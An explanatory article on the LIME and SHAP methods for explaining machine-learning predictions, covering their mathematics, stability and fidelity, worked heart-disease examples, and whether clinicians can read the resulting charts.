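# LIME and SHAP as explanations for non-expert users: how they work, how stable they are, and whether clinicians can use them

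## What LIME and SHAP show, and who has to read it

LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Given one case, such as a patient's record, each method scores the inputs by how much each one raised or lowered the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lundberg and Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017.

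A model's inputs, such as a patient's age, a cholesterol reading, or a word in an email, are called its *features*. Many models turn features into predictions in ways too complicated for anyone to follow. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees. Such a model is a *black box* to a user who can submit a record and get back a risk but cannot see how the model produced it. LIME treats every model as a black box, and so does SHAP in its general form. Both send the model *perturbations*, which are altered copies of the original record, and use its outputs to work out how much each feature mattered. The number assigned to each feature is its *attribution*.

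### One patient, three charts

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease at about one in three, and the doctor wants to know why. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked through such a case in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They trained a random forest on 1,189 records from five hospital systems, with 11 features per record, and picked one person at random, Patient 22. They set aside no data to test the model's accuracy, so the example is useful for learning to read the charts but not for cardiology.

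A SHAP *waterfall plot* starts at the model's average output over a set of reference patients. Each row adds one feature's attribution, red if it raises the prediction and blue if it lowers it, and the last row ends at the patient's own prediction. For Patient 22, the largest downward step was −0.15 for chest pain type. An upward step of 0.14 for ST slope, a reading from the electrocardiogram, nearly cancelled it. The steps summed to −0.1915, which Padmanabhan and colleagues give as roughly 36% below the average patient. From those two figures, the average prediction works out to about 53% and Patient 22's to about 34%.

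The LIME chart for the same prediction showed only five features, as bars on either side of zero. A flat ST slope raised the predicted risk (+0.19), while the absence of chest pain during exercise lowered it (−0.13). Chest pain type, the biggest downward step in the waterfall plot, had a bar of −0.02. LIME's bars do not add up to the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average patient's, so the doctor cannot check them by addition.

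The two charts match on ST slope but differ on which feature mainly lowered the risk. Both can be correct, because the two methods compute different quantities. But a doctor who sees only one chart cannot know that the other would show a different feature as the main one lowering the risk.

Both charts are *local explanations*, meaning that each explains one prediction. SHAP's summary plot, or *beeswarm*, is a *global explanation*, which describes the model across all patients. It has one row per feature and one dot per patient in every row. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's attribution for that patient, and its colour shows the feature's value, from low to high. In the heart-disease model, dots for low values of ST slope sat far to the left (lower risk) and those for high values far to the right, while the dots for fasting blood sugar bunched around zero.

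That plot shows what the model generally relies on, which matters to someone choosing or auditing a model, but it does not explain the prediction for Patient 22. SHAP's guide to the *beeswarm plot* notes that the default ordering, by average size of attribution, favours broad effects over rare but large ones. A feature near the bottom of the plot may still have determined the prediction for a particular patient.

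SHAP values are local, and global SHAP plots combine many of them, as Christoph Molnar explains in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2025), for example, presents LIME as the method for local interpretation and SHAP as the one for global insight. This confusion affects how readers interpret comparisons between the methods. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, by Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), ten clinicians rated LIME below a global SHAP plot, but they were partly rating answers to two different questions.

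### What the bars do not say about changing things

Hossain and colleagues also showed their clinicians *counterfactual statements*, which describe how a model's output would change if an input changed. One example was "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The 15% is a change in the model's predicted risk. Whether lowering cholesterol would protect this patient's heart is a causal question about the body, which clinicians cannot answer from a model that has learned only associations.

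Readers easily misread a waterfall plot as showing how the prediction would change if a feature changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients of 53 have a value around zero. The doctor would naturally, but perhaps wrongly, conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. The paper shows a case in which the SHAP values for age rise with age among a patient's nearest neighbours, yet the model's output for that patient falls when only the age increases. This happens because a change in age can also shift the attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the age values alone leaves those shifts out. The SHAP values for a feature show exactly how the prediction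 would change with that feature only for an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately from the rest.

### Two kinds of non-expert

A *non-expert user* here is anyone without training in machine learning. This includes both lay people, such as patients or people refused a bank loan, and clinicians. Unlike lay people, clinicians know what an ST slope is and whether it should matter, but they may not know what "−0.15" is measured against.

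The original case for LIME relied on what clinicians already know. Ribeiro and colleagues described a model that predicts flu, with sneezing and headache listed as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction. The example is appealing, but it was an illustration that involved no actual doctors.

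Medical knowledge does not help a cardiologist with the conventions of the chart. According to SHAP's guide to the *waterfall plot*, the bars for XGBoost classifiers, a popular family of models, are in log-odds by default, not percentage points. A bar of +1 therefore raises a risk of 50% to 73%, but a risk of 5% only to about 12.5%.

European law also separates the two readers. As Günther and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and a doctor using a diagnostic model could count as a deployer. People affected by certain decisions have a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The provider's duties apply from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

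### Stability and fidelity

"Stable" has at least three meanings in this field, and a method can pass on one and fail on another.

The doctor might request Patient 22's LIME chart twice and see exercise-induced chest pain at the top of the list the first time and cholesterol the second. If the model, patient and settings haven't changed, the method lacks *run-to-run stability*. LIME can have this problem because it draws its perturbations at random.

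*Input stability* means that similar patients get similar explanations. If two patients differ only by one point of cholesterol and get the same predicted risk, their explanation charts should look alike. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) argues that when similar cases get differing explanations, it is not credible that all of them are correct. However, the model itself sometimes changes sharply between similar patients, and an accurate explanation must then change too. Readers should worry when an explanation changes much more than the model does, because *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that such an explanation must be substantially wrong for some nearby input.

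Explanations can also be *sensitive to settings*. SHAP compares each patient with a baseline that the analyst chooses. Being 60 may raise the predicted risk relative to the general population but lower it relative to a ward of 75-year-olds. Each baseline produces the same chart every time, so the difference comes from the analyst's choice, and the analyst may not tell the doctor which baseline was used.

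A separate property, *fidelity*, is how closely the explanation matches the model. The LIME chart implies that if Patient 22 had chest pain during exercise, the predicted risk would be about 13 points higher. Someone with access to the model can check this by changing that entry and rerunning the model. A rise of 12 points would support the chart, while a rise of 2 points would count against it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generalizes this check by querying the model and its simple stand-in on the same inputs and averaging the squared difference between their outputs.

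The measured fit depends on which inputs one uses. In a test on artificial data, Burger found an average squared difference of 0.109 close to the case being explained and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test points lay close to the case, so the poor fit there had little effect on the overall score.

Papers do not use these words consistently. Molnar's chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* uses "stability" both for how little explanations differ between similar patients and for how little they change with random sampling. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as names for the same idea but finds many different formulas for it. A claim that a method "is stable" therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers varied.

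An explanation can also be perfectly stable and still misrepresent the model. A program that prints the same chart for every patient, with age on top, never varies between runs or inputs and has no settings to be sensitive to, but its chart is false for any model that relies on different features in different patients. Explanations can also change while fidelity stays the same. Burger explained 250 predictions of an income model with LIME's fitting procedure, then repeated this with a new sample of the same kind. The top feature changed in 8% of cases, while the average disagreement with the model stayed at 0.00642. Several straight-line approximations can fit a curved model about equally well and still rank the features differently.

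An explanation with high fidelity can still be unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if every weight is shown. LIME therefore shows only a handful of bars, which makes its explanation incomplete.

An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount the case of a risk model that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. The data contained this pattern because these patients typically received more aggressive care. A faithful chart would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to treat patients on that basis. A doctor who knows the field might catch the error, which is the best argument for showing clinicians such charts.

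### What a study can measure

Whether a chart helps its reader is a question about people, and user studies measure at least four different things under that name.

If a cardiologist puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% with a waterfall plot attached, and settles on 35%, researchers can measure four different things. The cardiologist's rating of the plot's clarity, perhaps four out of five, measures *perceived understanding*. *Tested understanding* is measured by asking a question with a right answer, such as which of two changes to the record would raise the model's output more. The move from 20% to 35%, three quarters of the way to the model's figure, measures *acceptance*. Judging whether the move was wise requires a measure of *decision accuracy*, which is how often the final judgement turns out to be correct.

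Higher acceptance of a model's advice can mean lower diagnostic accuracy. Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the doctor alone in 85. A chart so persuasive that the doctor always follows the model would maximize acceptance but reduce correct diagnoses from 85 to 80. The chart would still look successful in a study that reported only acceptance or only ratings.

The type of study also limits the conclusion. A mathematical proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, but a doctor cannot tell from the explanation whether the hospital's model meets them. Computer experiments such as Burger's can measure how often attributions change on particular data and models, but they don't involve readers, so they cannot show whether anyone was misled or helped.

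Experiments with people can show that a chart caused a difference if researchers compare participants who saw it with similar participants who did not. The result holds for the people, task and outcome they chose. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* describes Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's distinction between testing professionals on their real task and testing lay people on a simplified one. The simplified test is cheaper and its participants are easier to find, so researchers may be tempted to apply its results to radiologists who never took part.

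Interviews are good at finding problems a questionnaire would miss, such as a physician reading a bar in the chart as a treatment recommendation. They are poor evidence of how common that reading is, and the changes clinicians ask for may not improve their decisions. A literature review can show which findings recur across many studies, but those studies may use the same term for different measures. If half of them measured "understanding" with ratings and the other half with test scores, a combined result would not be a valid measure of either.

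## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

The bars in Patient 22's LIME chart are the coefficients of a small linear model. LIME fits this model, called a *local surrogate*, to imitate the black box near one input, then presents the coefficients as an explanation of the black box.

Ribeiro and colleagues first translate the input into components that a person can read, each either present or absent. An email classifier may use word embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent words), but LIME describes the email by the words it contains. Every component is present in the original email. LIME creates perturbations by removing components at random, converts each perturbation back into a form the model accepts, and records the model's output. It gives more weight to perturbations closer to the original, chooses a small number K of components to show, and fits a linear model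 to the weighted outputs using those components. The chart displays the K coefficients.

### The objective and the kernel

Formally, LIME's explanation of an input x is the solution to a minimization problem:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model and G is the set of candidate surrogates, such as all linear models of the components. L measures how badly a candidate g approximates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The solution, ξ(x), is the surrogate that best balances matching the black box near x with being simple enough to read.

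For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all perturbations. Each one appears in two forms: z is the version that the model accepts, such as a full email, and z′ is the same perturbation as a list of ones and zeros for present and absent components. The bracket is the gap between the black box's output and the surrogate's. The weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel:

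πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures the distance between the perturbation and the original, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for a perturbation identical to the original, 0.37 at a distance of σ, and 0.02 at twice that distance. A narrow kernel fits the surrogate mostly to near-copies of the original, while a wide one also gives weight to very different inputs. SHAP's general method fits the same kind of weighted regression with a different kernel.

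The penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other, so it limits the explanation to K bars. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the answer with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They relax the Lasso penalty until K components have non-zero coefficients, then refit those components by ordinary least squares. The software library that most people use selects components differently by default. For six bars or fewer, it adds components one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits all the components at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

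LIME's running time depends on how quickly the model makes predictions, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbations of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

### Deleted words and grey patches

In text, "absent" means that LIME has deleted the word. By default the library removes every occurrence of the word, and it deletes a random number of different words, from one to all of them. From the sentence "the new tablets stopped the pain", LIME might send the model "new tablets pain" or "the stopped the pain". Both are ungrammatical, but that doesn't affect a model that only counts words. For a model that uses word order, the user can tell the library to put a placeholder where each deleted word stood.

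Ribeiro and colleagues used this version to inspect a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. In the post they examined, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", fragments of the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not help it classify posts from elsewhere, and anyone who can read English could see the problem in the chart.

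For images, LIME first divides the picture into *super-pixels*, contiguous patches of similar colour. The library keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, and by default fills a removed patch with its own average colour. Ribeiro and colleagues used plain grey instead. When Inception classified a photograph of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, the patches with the largest positive weights lay along the fretboard, which both instruments have, so the error looked reasonable.

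How LIME fills in a hidden patch affects what the weights mean. If a patch of an X-ray is already almost uniform, replacing it with its average colour changes almost nothing, so LIME will give it a weight near zero even if the model's prediction depended on its smoothness.

### Redrawn values in tables

For tables, LIME replaces values because it can't delete a feature such as a patient's age. By default, it first divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is in the top quarter, the component might be "systolic pressure over 145", which is present in any perturbation whose pressure is also over 145 and absent in any other. For a categorical feature, such as type of chest pain, the component is present if the perturbation has the same category as the patient.

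According to its documentation, LIME by default uses 5,000 perturbations for tabular data, at most ten features in the explanation, and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The surrogate is a *ridge regression*, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks all coefficients a little towards zero. The library sets the penalty strength to 1, which is too weak to matter with 5,000 perturbations.

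Published descriptions differ on where LIME centres its perturbations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) write in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* that LIME generates them around the original input. According to LIME's documentation, it draws them from a normal distribution centred on the feature's mean in the training data, unless the user turns on the "sample_around_instance" option.

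Neither description fits the default in *lime tabular*, the library's module for tables. With binning on, as it is by default, the code picks a bin for each feature, in proportion to how many training records fall into it, and then draws a value from within that bin. The "sample_around_instance" option has no effect. Default perturbations therefore come from the whole range of the training data, and a healthy 30-year-old gets the same mixture of invented patients as a sick 80-year-old. If the user turns binning off, the code draws from a normal distribution around the training mean, or around the patient if the user has also switched on "sample_around_instance".

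The explanation is local only because of the weights. *LIME and Neighborhood* points out that this is a design choice, since a method could also draw more of its samples near the case, as Craven and Shavlik did in 1996.

For tables, the default weights only weakly favor perturbations close to the patient. With binned features, the squared distance D² is the number of features in which a perturbation differs from the patient. The library also takes the square root of the kernel in the original paper, which makes the weights fall more slowly with distance. By this formula, a perturbation that differs from the patient in every feature still has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. The paper's formula would give it 0.17. Most perturbations are also far from the patient, because each numerical feature has only about a one in four chance of falling in the patient's bin. With 11 such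 features, the average perturbation shares fewer than three bins with the patient.

The default for text is much more local. An email with half of its distinct words removed has a weight of about 0.5, while one with 90% removed has a weight of 0.02.

LIME also draws each feature separately. Gruber explains in *LIME and Sampling* that this discards all correlation between features and can produce impossible cases. A perturbed patient might have a systolic pressure of 105 and a diastolic pressure of 110, although systolic pressure is by definition higher. The black box will still return a risk for this patient, and LIME will use it to fit the surrogate. Gruber did not encounter explanations distorted by this and suggests that most of the models used behave smoothly where data are sparse. The problem would be worse for a model that behaves erratically on such inputs.

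### One invented patient, step by step

In this invented example, a model estimates a 60% risk of heart disease for a patient aged 66, with a systolic pressure of 152 and cholesterol of 190. Based on quartiles of the training data, the patient falls into the bins "age over 61", "pressure over 145" and "cholesterol up to 200". A real run would use 5,000 perturbations, but this example uses seven plus the original so that the calculation can be done by hand.

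| Age | Pressure | Cholesterol | Components present | Model's risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 152 | 190 | all (the patient) | 60% | 1.00 |
| 48 | 158 | 185 | pressure, cholesterol | 30% | 0.74 |
| 70 | 118 | 194 | age, cholesterol | 40% | 0.74 |
| 63 | 149 | 262 | age, pressure | 68% | 0.74 |
| 52 | 127 | 178 | cholesterol | 20% | 0.55 |
| 57 | 161 | 231 | pressure | 36% | 0.55 |
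| 68 | 134 | 247 | age | 46% | 0.55 |
| 44 | 121 | 218 | none | 24% | 0.41 |

The third row, with an age of 70, matches the patient on age because both ages are over 61. The surrogate uses only whether each age falls in the patient's bin, not the age itself. The weights are calculated using the default width for three features, which is 0.75 × √3, or 1.30.

If the user has asked for two bars, LIME tries each component alone and finds that age explains the most, about 67% of the weighted variation in the model's output. Adding blood pressure brings this to 94%, so cholesterol drops off the chart. A weighted linear fit to the two remaining components gives:

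risk ≈ 18 + 27 × (age over 61) + 17 × (pressure over 145)

Each bracket is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is absent. For the patient, the surrogate predicts 18 + 27 + 17 = 62%, close to the model's 60%. The chart would show bars of +0.27 for age and +0.17 for pressure. This calculation leaves out the ridge penalty, which would shrink the bars by almost half with eight rows but by well under 1% with 5,000.

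### How to read a coefficient

The model's weighted average risk is 54.5% in the four rows where age is over 61 and 27.9% in the other four. The difference, about 27 points, is the age coefficient. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, as the number of perturbations grows, LIME's coefficients for tables converge to values that can be calculated from averages of the model's output. Under the default settings, LIME draws each feature independently and the kernel multiplies one factor per feature, so each coefficient is the weighted average output with the component present minus the weighted average with it absent.

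A LIME bar thus compares the patient's bin with all the other bins together, so a patient in the middle of the range can get a short bar even when the feature strongly affects the model's predictions. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk for every unit of systolic pressure, and the average pressures in the four bins are 110, 125, 140 and 165. A patient in the top bin gets a coefficient of +20 points, because 165 is 40 units above the average of the other three bins. A patient in the third bin gets only about +3 points, because 140 is less than 7 units above the average of the rest. The model uses pressure in the same way for both patients, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the short bar that the model hardly uses blood pressure.

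*Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that for a linear black box, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives, or slopes, which measure how much its output changes per unit of each feature. In the example, the coefficients of +20 and +3 both come from the same slope of half a point per unit, multiplied by 40 and by about 7. Doubling the slope would double both coefficients.

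The model has learned only associations, so the +17 for pressure in the invented chart does not mean that lowering this patient's pressure would protect their heart. The coefficient also does not show how much the model's own output would change if only this patient's pressure changed, because the 17 points are an average over records that also differ in age and cholesterol. When pressure alone leaves the patient's bin, as in the third row of the table, the predicted risk falls by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. Among the younger records with low cholesterol, the same change lowers it by only 10, from 30% to 20%. The bar also does not specify a new value, since "not over 145" covers both 140 and 100. If the patient's pressure fell from 152 to 146, the surrogate would predict no change even if the black box's prediction changed sharply, because both values are in the same bin.

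A yes-or-no feature such as chest pain during exercise has only one alternative value, so rerunning the model with that value flipped is a fair test of the feature's bar. Even then, the bar is an average over many invented patients and may not equal the change for a particular patient. Bars for words come closest to a direct prediction because they estimate the effect of deleting the word. But that effect can depend on which other words are deleted. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, while deleting both words removes the opinion, and separate coefficients for the two words cannot capture both results.

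### Two limits that the authors named

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some components cannot represent what a model uses. Their example is a model that labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone. Greying out any one patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no single patch explains the label, and a chart of patches cannot show that the model relied on the overall tone. A model that had learned to recognize a hospital from the overall brightness of its X-rays would pose the same problem. LIME would still highlight some patches, and a radiologist might try to find a medical meaning in them.

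Binning creates a milder version of this problem in tabular data. A surrogate whose only input is whether blood pressure is over 145 cannot reproduce a model that treats 150 and 170 differently. *Explaining the Explainer* shows that the surrogate's error near the patient generally stays above zero, even though the black box in that paper is linear and should be the easiest kind to imitate.

LIME's linear surrogate may also be unable to explain a prediction faithfully if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the patient. Suppose two drugs are safe together, and a model predicts a higher risk for patients who take exactly one of them. Adding the first drug then raises the predicted risk for patients who don't take the second and lowers it for those who do, so a single bar for each drug can't represent its effect.

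The LIME paper's evidence that linear surrogates are often good enough came from models whose workings could be checked. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained on product reviews and restricted to at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on average. This is a good result for finding the right features, but it doesn't test whether LIME gave them the right weights. The models were also much simpler than those for which people need LIME.

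### The fit score

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for both limits, which was to estimate how faithful the surrogate is on the perturbations and show this estimate to the user. The library calculates it as R², the share of the weighted variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (weighted squared errors of the surrogate) / (weighted squared deviations of the outputs from their average)

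For the invented patient, the surrogate with two bars has an R² of 0.94. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define local fidelity as an unweighted form of R². A score of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model exactly on the perturbations, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than always answering with the average output. The score can be negative on perturbations that the surrogate was not fitted to, which means that it does worse than the average would.

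A low score is a good reason to distrust a chart, but a high one is weaker evidence in its favour. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a high score may only mean that the perturbations were too easy and uniform, or that the kernel gave almost all of them very little weight. In the second case, the surrogate only has to match the model on a few near-copies of the original.

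The default kernel for tables has the opposite weakness. Even the most distant perturbations keep 41% of their weight, so the score mostly reflects how well the surrogate fits the training population as a whole. A surrogate could describe typical patients well and this patient badly and still score highly. In Burger's test on artificial data, for example, the fit was worst close to the case being explained, which an overall figure can hide. A more direct check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the patient with the model's own, 62% against 60% in the invented case. The library returns both the score and the surrogate's prediction with every explanation, but its standard chart shows neither, so a doctor will see them only if someone adds them to the display.

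## How SHAP divides a prediction among features, and how it differs from LIME

SHAP's bars add up to the difference between the prediction for a patient and a baseline, whereas LIME's need not add up to any particular total. SHAP divides this difference among the features using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally.

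### Averaging over the orders of joining

Shapley's rule needs a function v that gives the worth of every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in v when they join. A player's *Shapley value* is their average credit over all possible joining orders.

When the rule explains a prediction, the players are the features. Take again the invented patient of 66 with a systolic pressure of 152, cholesterol of 190 and a predicted risk of 60%. Compare them with one reference person, aged 44, with a pressure of 121, cholesterol of 218 and a predicted risk of 24%. A feature that has joined has the patient's value, and one that has not has the reference person's. Suppose also that the model reacts only to whether age is over 61, pressure over 145 and cholesterol over 200, so that its eight possible outputs are the ones LIME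 collected. The credits, in percentage points, are then:

| Order of joining | Age | Pressure | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, pressure, cholesterol | +22 | +22 | −8 |
| Age, cholesterol, pressure | +22 | +20 | −6 |
| Pressure, age, cholesterol | +32 | +12 | −8 |
| Pressure, cholesterol, age | +30 | +12 | −6 |
| Cholesterol, age, pressure | +20 | +20 | −4 |
| Cholesterol, pressure, age | +30 | +10 | −4 |
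| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+26** | **+16** | **−6** |

In the top row, adding age raises the risk from 24% to 46%, adding blood pressure raises it to 68%, and adding cholesterol lowers it to 60%. In every order, the changes add up to 36 percentage points, the gap between 24% and 60%, so the features' average changes do too.

The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

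φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i. M is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when S contains one. For age, this gives 22/3 + 32/6 + 20/6 + 30/3 = 26.

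LIME's bars for this patient were +27 for age and +17 for pressure, and a third bar for cholesterol would have been −6. The two methods nearly agree here because each feature has a broadly similar effect whatever the values of the other two. Their results can differ more when features interact strongly.

### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined the worth of a coalition as the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known:

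v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

SHAP values are the Shapley values of a function that gives the model's expected output given the features that are known. This function equals the model's average output when no features are known, which is where a waterfall plot starts, and the prediction when all of them are known.

The paper's central theorem concerns additive explanations, which have the form g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME's linear surrogate has this form too. Lundberg and Lee wanted the attributions φᵢ to have three properties:

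- *Local accuracy*: the baseline φ₀ plus the attributions of the features present equals the model's output for the case.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- *Consistency*: if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as it does in another, its attribution in that model is at least as large.

According to the theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee derived this from a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, and concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values, including LIME with its usual settings, must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

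The theorem is false as stated. It needs a fourth property, *symmetry*, which requires that two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2016) listed symmetry among their assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but a year later they argued that it was redundant. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A simple counterexample is a rule that always adds features in alphabetical order. Its credits add up correctly and satisfy consistency, yet two features that the model treats identically can get different credits because of their names. Restoring symmetry makes the theorem true without changing any SHAP values already computed.

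### Kernel SHAP

Averaging over all orders soon becomes impractical, since M features form 2ᴹ coalitions: 2,048 for the 11 features of the heart-disease model, and more than a billion for 30. Kernel SHAP avoids working through the orders by fitting LIME's kind of weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem identifies the settings that make the regression's coefficients equal the Shapley values. The complexity penalty Ω must be zero, and the weight of a coalition must be:

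π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

|z′| is the number of features present, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the baseline and the patient's prediction exactly, a property called local accuracy. Software replaces the infinite weights with a very large number or builds the two conditions into the equations.

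LIME gives the most weight to near-copies of the patient's record, while Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to near-copies and to records that share almost none of the patient's values. With 11 features, a coalition that includes all but one of the patient's values has a weight of 0.09, as does a coalition that includes only one. A coalition of five has a weight of 0.0007. In the 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree with ten features using both kernels, and for some features the estimated effects had opposite directions.

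Because SHAP lacks this penalty, it can't drop cholesterol from the chart to keep it short, as LIME can. It has to keep cholesterol's −6 or the bars would no longer add up. When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP samples them at random, in proportion to the kernel, as Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) describe in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. This introduces some sampling error into its values.

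### The sickness score, by hand

Lundberg and Lee tested explanations on 30 people using a small example that shows how much the methods can differ. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with only one, and 2 with both. The patient in the example has both.

With a symptom-free person as the baseline, there are two orders to average. If fever joins first, it adds 5 and cough then takes away 3. If cough joins first, the credits swap. Each symptom therefore gets (5 − 3)/2 = +1, and the two attributions add up to the patient's score of 2. (The alphabetical rule would give cough +5 and fever −3.)

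For LIME, suppose that the four combinations occur equally often among the perturbations and that each removed symptom multiplies a perturbation's weight by q:

| Fever | Cough | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | 5 | q |
| no | yes | 5 | q |
| no | no | 0 | q² |

Without a penalty, the coefficient for fever is the weighted average score with fever minus the weighted average score without it:

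(2 + 5q)/(1 + q) − 5q/(q + q²) = (5q − 3)/(1 + q)

Cough gets the same coefficient. A very narrow kernel, with q close to 0, gives each symptom a coefficient of nearly −3. At q = 0.6 both coefficients are zero, so the chart shows no bar for either symptom, and with equal weights (q = 1) each is +1. Whether the chart shows fever as raising or lowering the score therefore depends only on the kernel width.

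The sign changes within the range of realistic settings. For a table with two columns, the LIME library's default gives q = 0.64 and bars of +0.13. At the same width, the original paper's kernel, which lacks the square root that the library applies, gives q = 0.41 and bars of −0.67.

The −3 and the +1 are both correct, but they measure different things. With a narrow kernel, LIME measures the effect of having the fever on top of the cough. If the fever alone went away, the patient's score would rise from 2 to 5, so the fever lowers the score by 3. SHAP's +1 is the fever's fair share of the 2 points that separate this patient from a healthy person. A doctor who took the +1 to mean that curing the fever would lower the score would be wrong, because the score would rise.

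Neither method's answer can replace the other's. LIME's narrow surrogate predicts a score of 8 for a healthy person, whose real score is 0. If LIME weights all samples equally, its bars match SHAP's, but its surrogate predicts 4 for the patient instead of 2, which violates local accuracy. The bars match only because this example has two features.

### Tree SHAP

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues published Tree SHAP, a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, such as random forests. It calculates the worth of a coalition from the trees themselves. It follows the patient's branch at a split on a feature in the coalition, and follows both branches at any other split, weighting each by the share of training records that went that way. The algorithm keeps track of all the coalitions at once as it moves through a tree, so it needs neither 2ᴹ separate calculations nor random sampling,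 and two runs on the same patient give the same values.

Tree SHAP's values are exact for a particular definition of v. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, distinguish this version of Tree SHAP from another that fills in absent features with values from reference data. Each version computes its own values exactly, but the two can give different values for the same patient.

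### Choosing a baseline

SHAP's attributions for the sickness score also depend on a setting, the baseline population. If a share p of that population has a fever and the same share has a cough, independently of each other, the average score is 10p − 8p². Each of the patient's two symptoms gets half the difference between the patient's score of 2 and that average. When 10% of people have each symptom, the average is 0.92 and each attribution is +0.54. At 25%, the average is 2 and each attribution is zero. At 50%, the average is 3 and each attribution is −0.5.

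None of these results is a mistake. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP values as explaining why the model produced this output rather than its average output. People usually want an explanation when a different result would have seemed more natural, but the average may not seem natural to anyone. For example, in the population where half the people have each symptom, the average score is 3, which no combination of symptoms can produce. An analyst can instead compare the patient with one real person, as in the cardiac example, but must then justify the choice of person.

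Even for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value depends on the baseline. It is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average: φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). The model in the earlier example adds half a point of risk per unit of systolic pressure. If the average pressure is 135, a patient at 165 gets +15 and one at 140 gets +2.5. As with LIME, a short bar may mean only that the patient is near the average.

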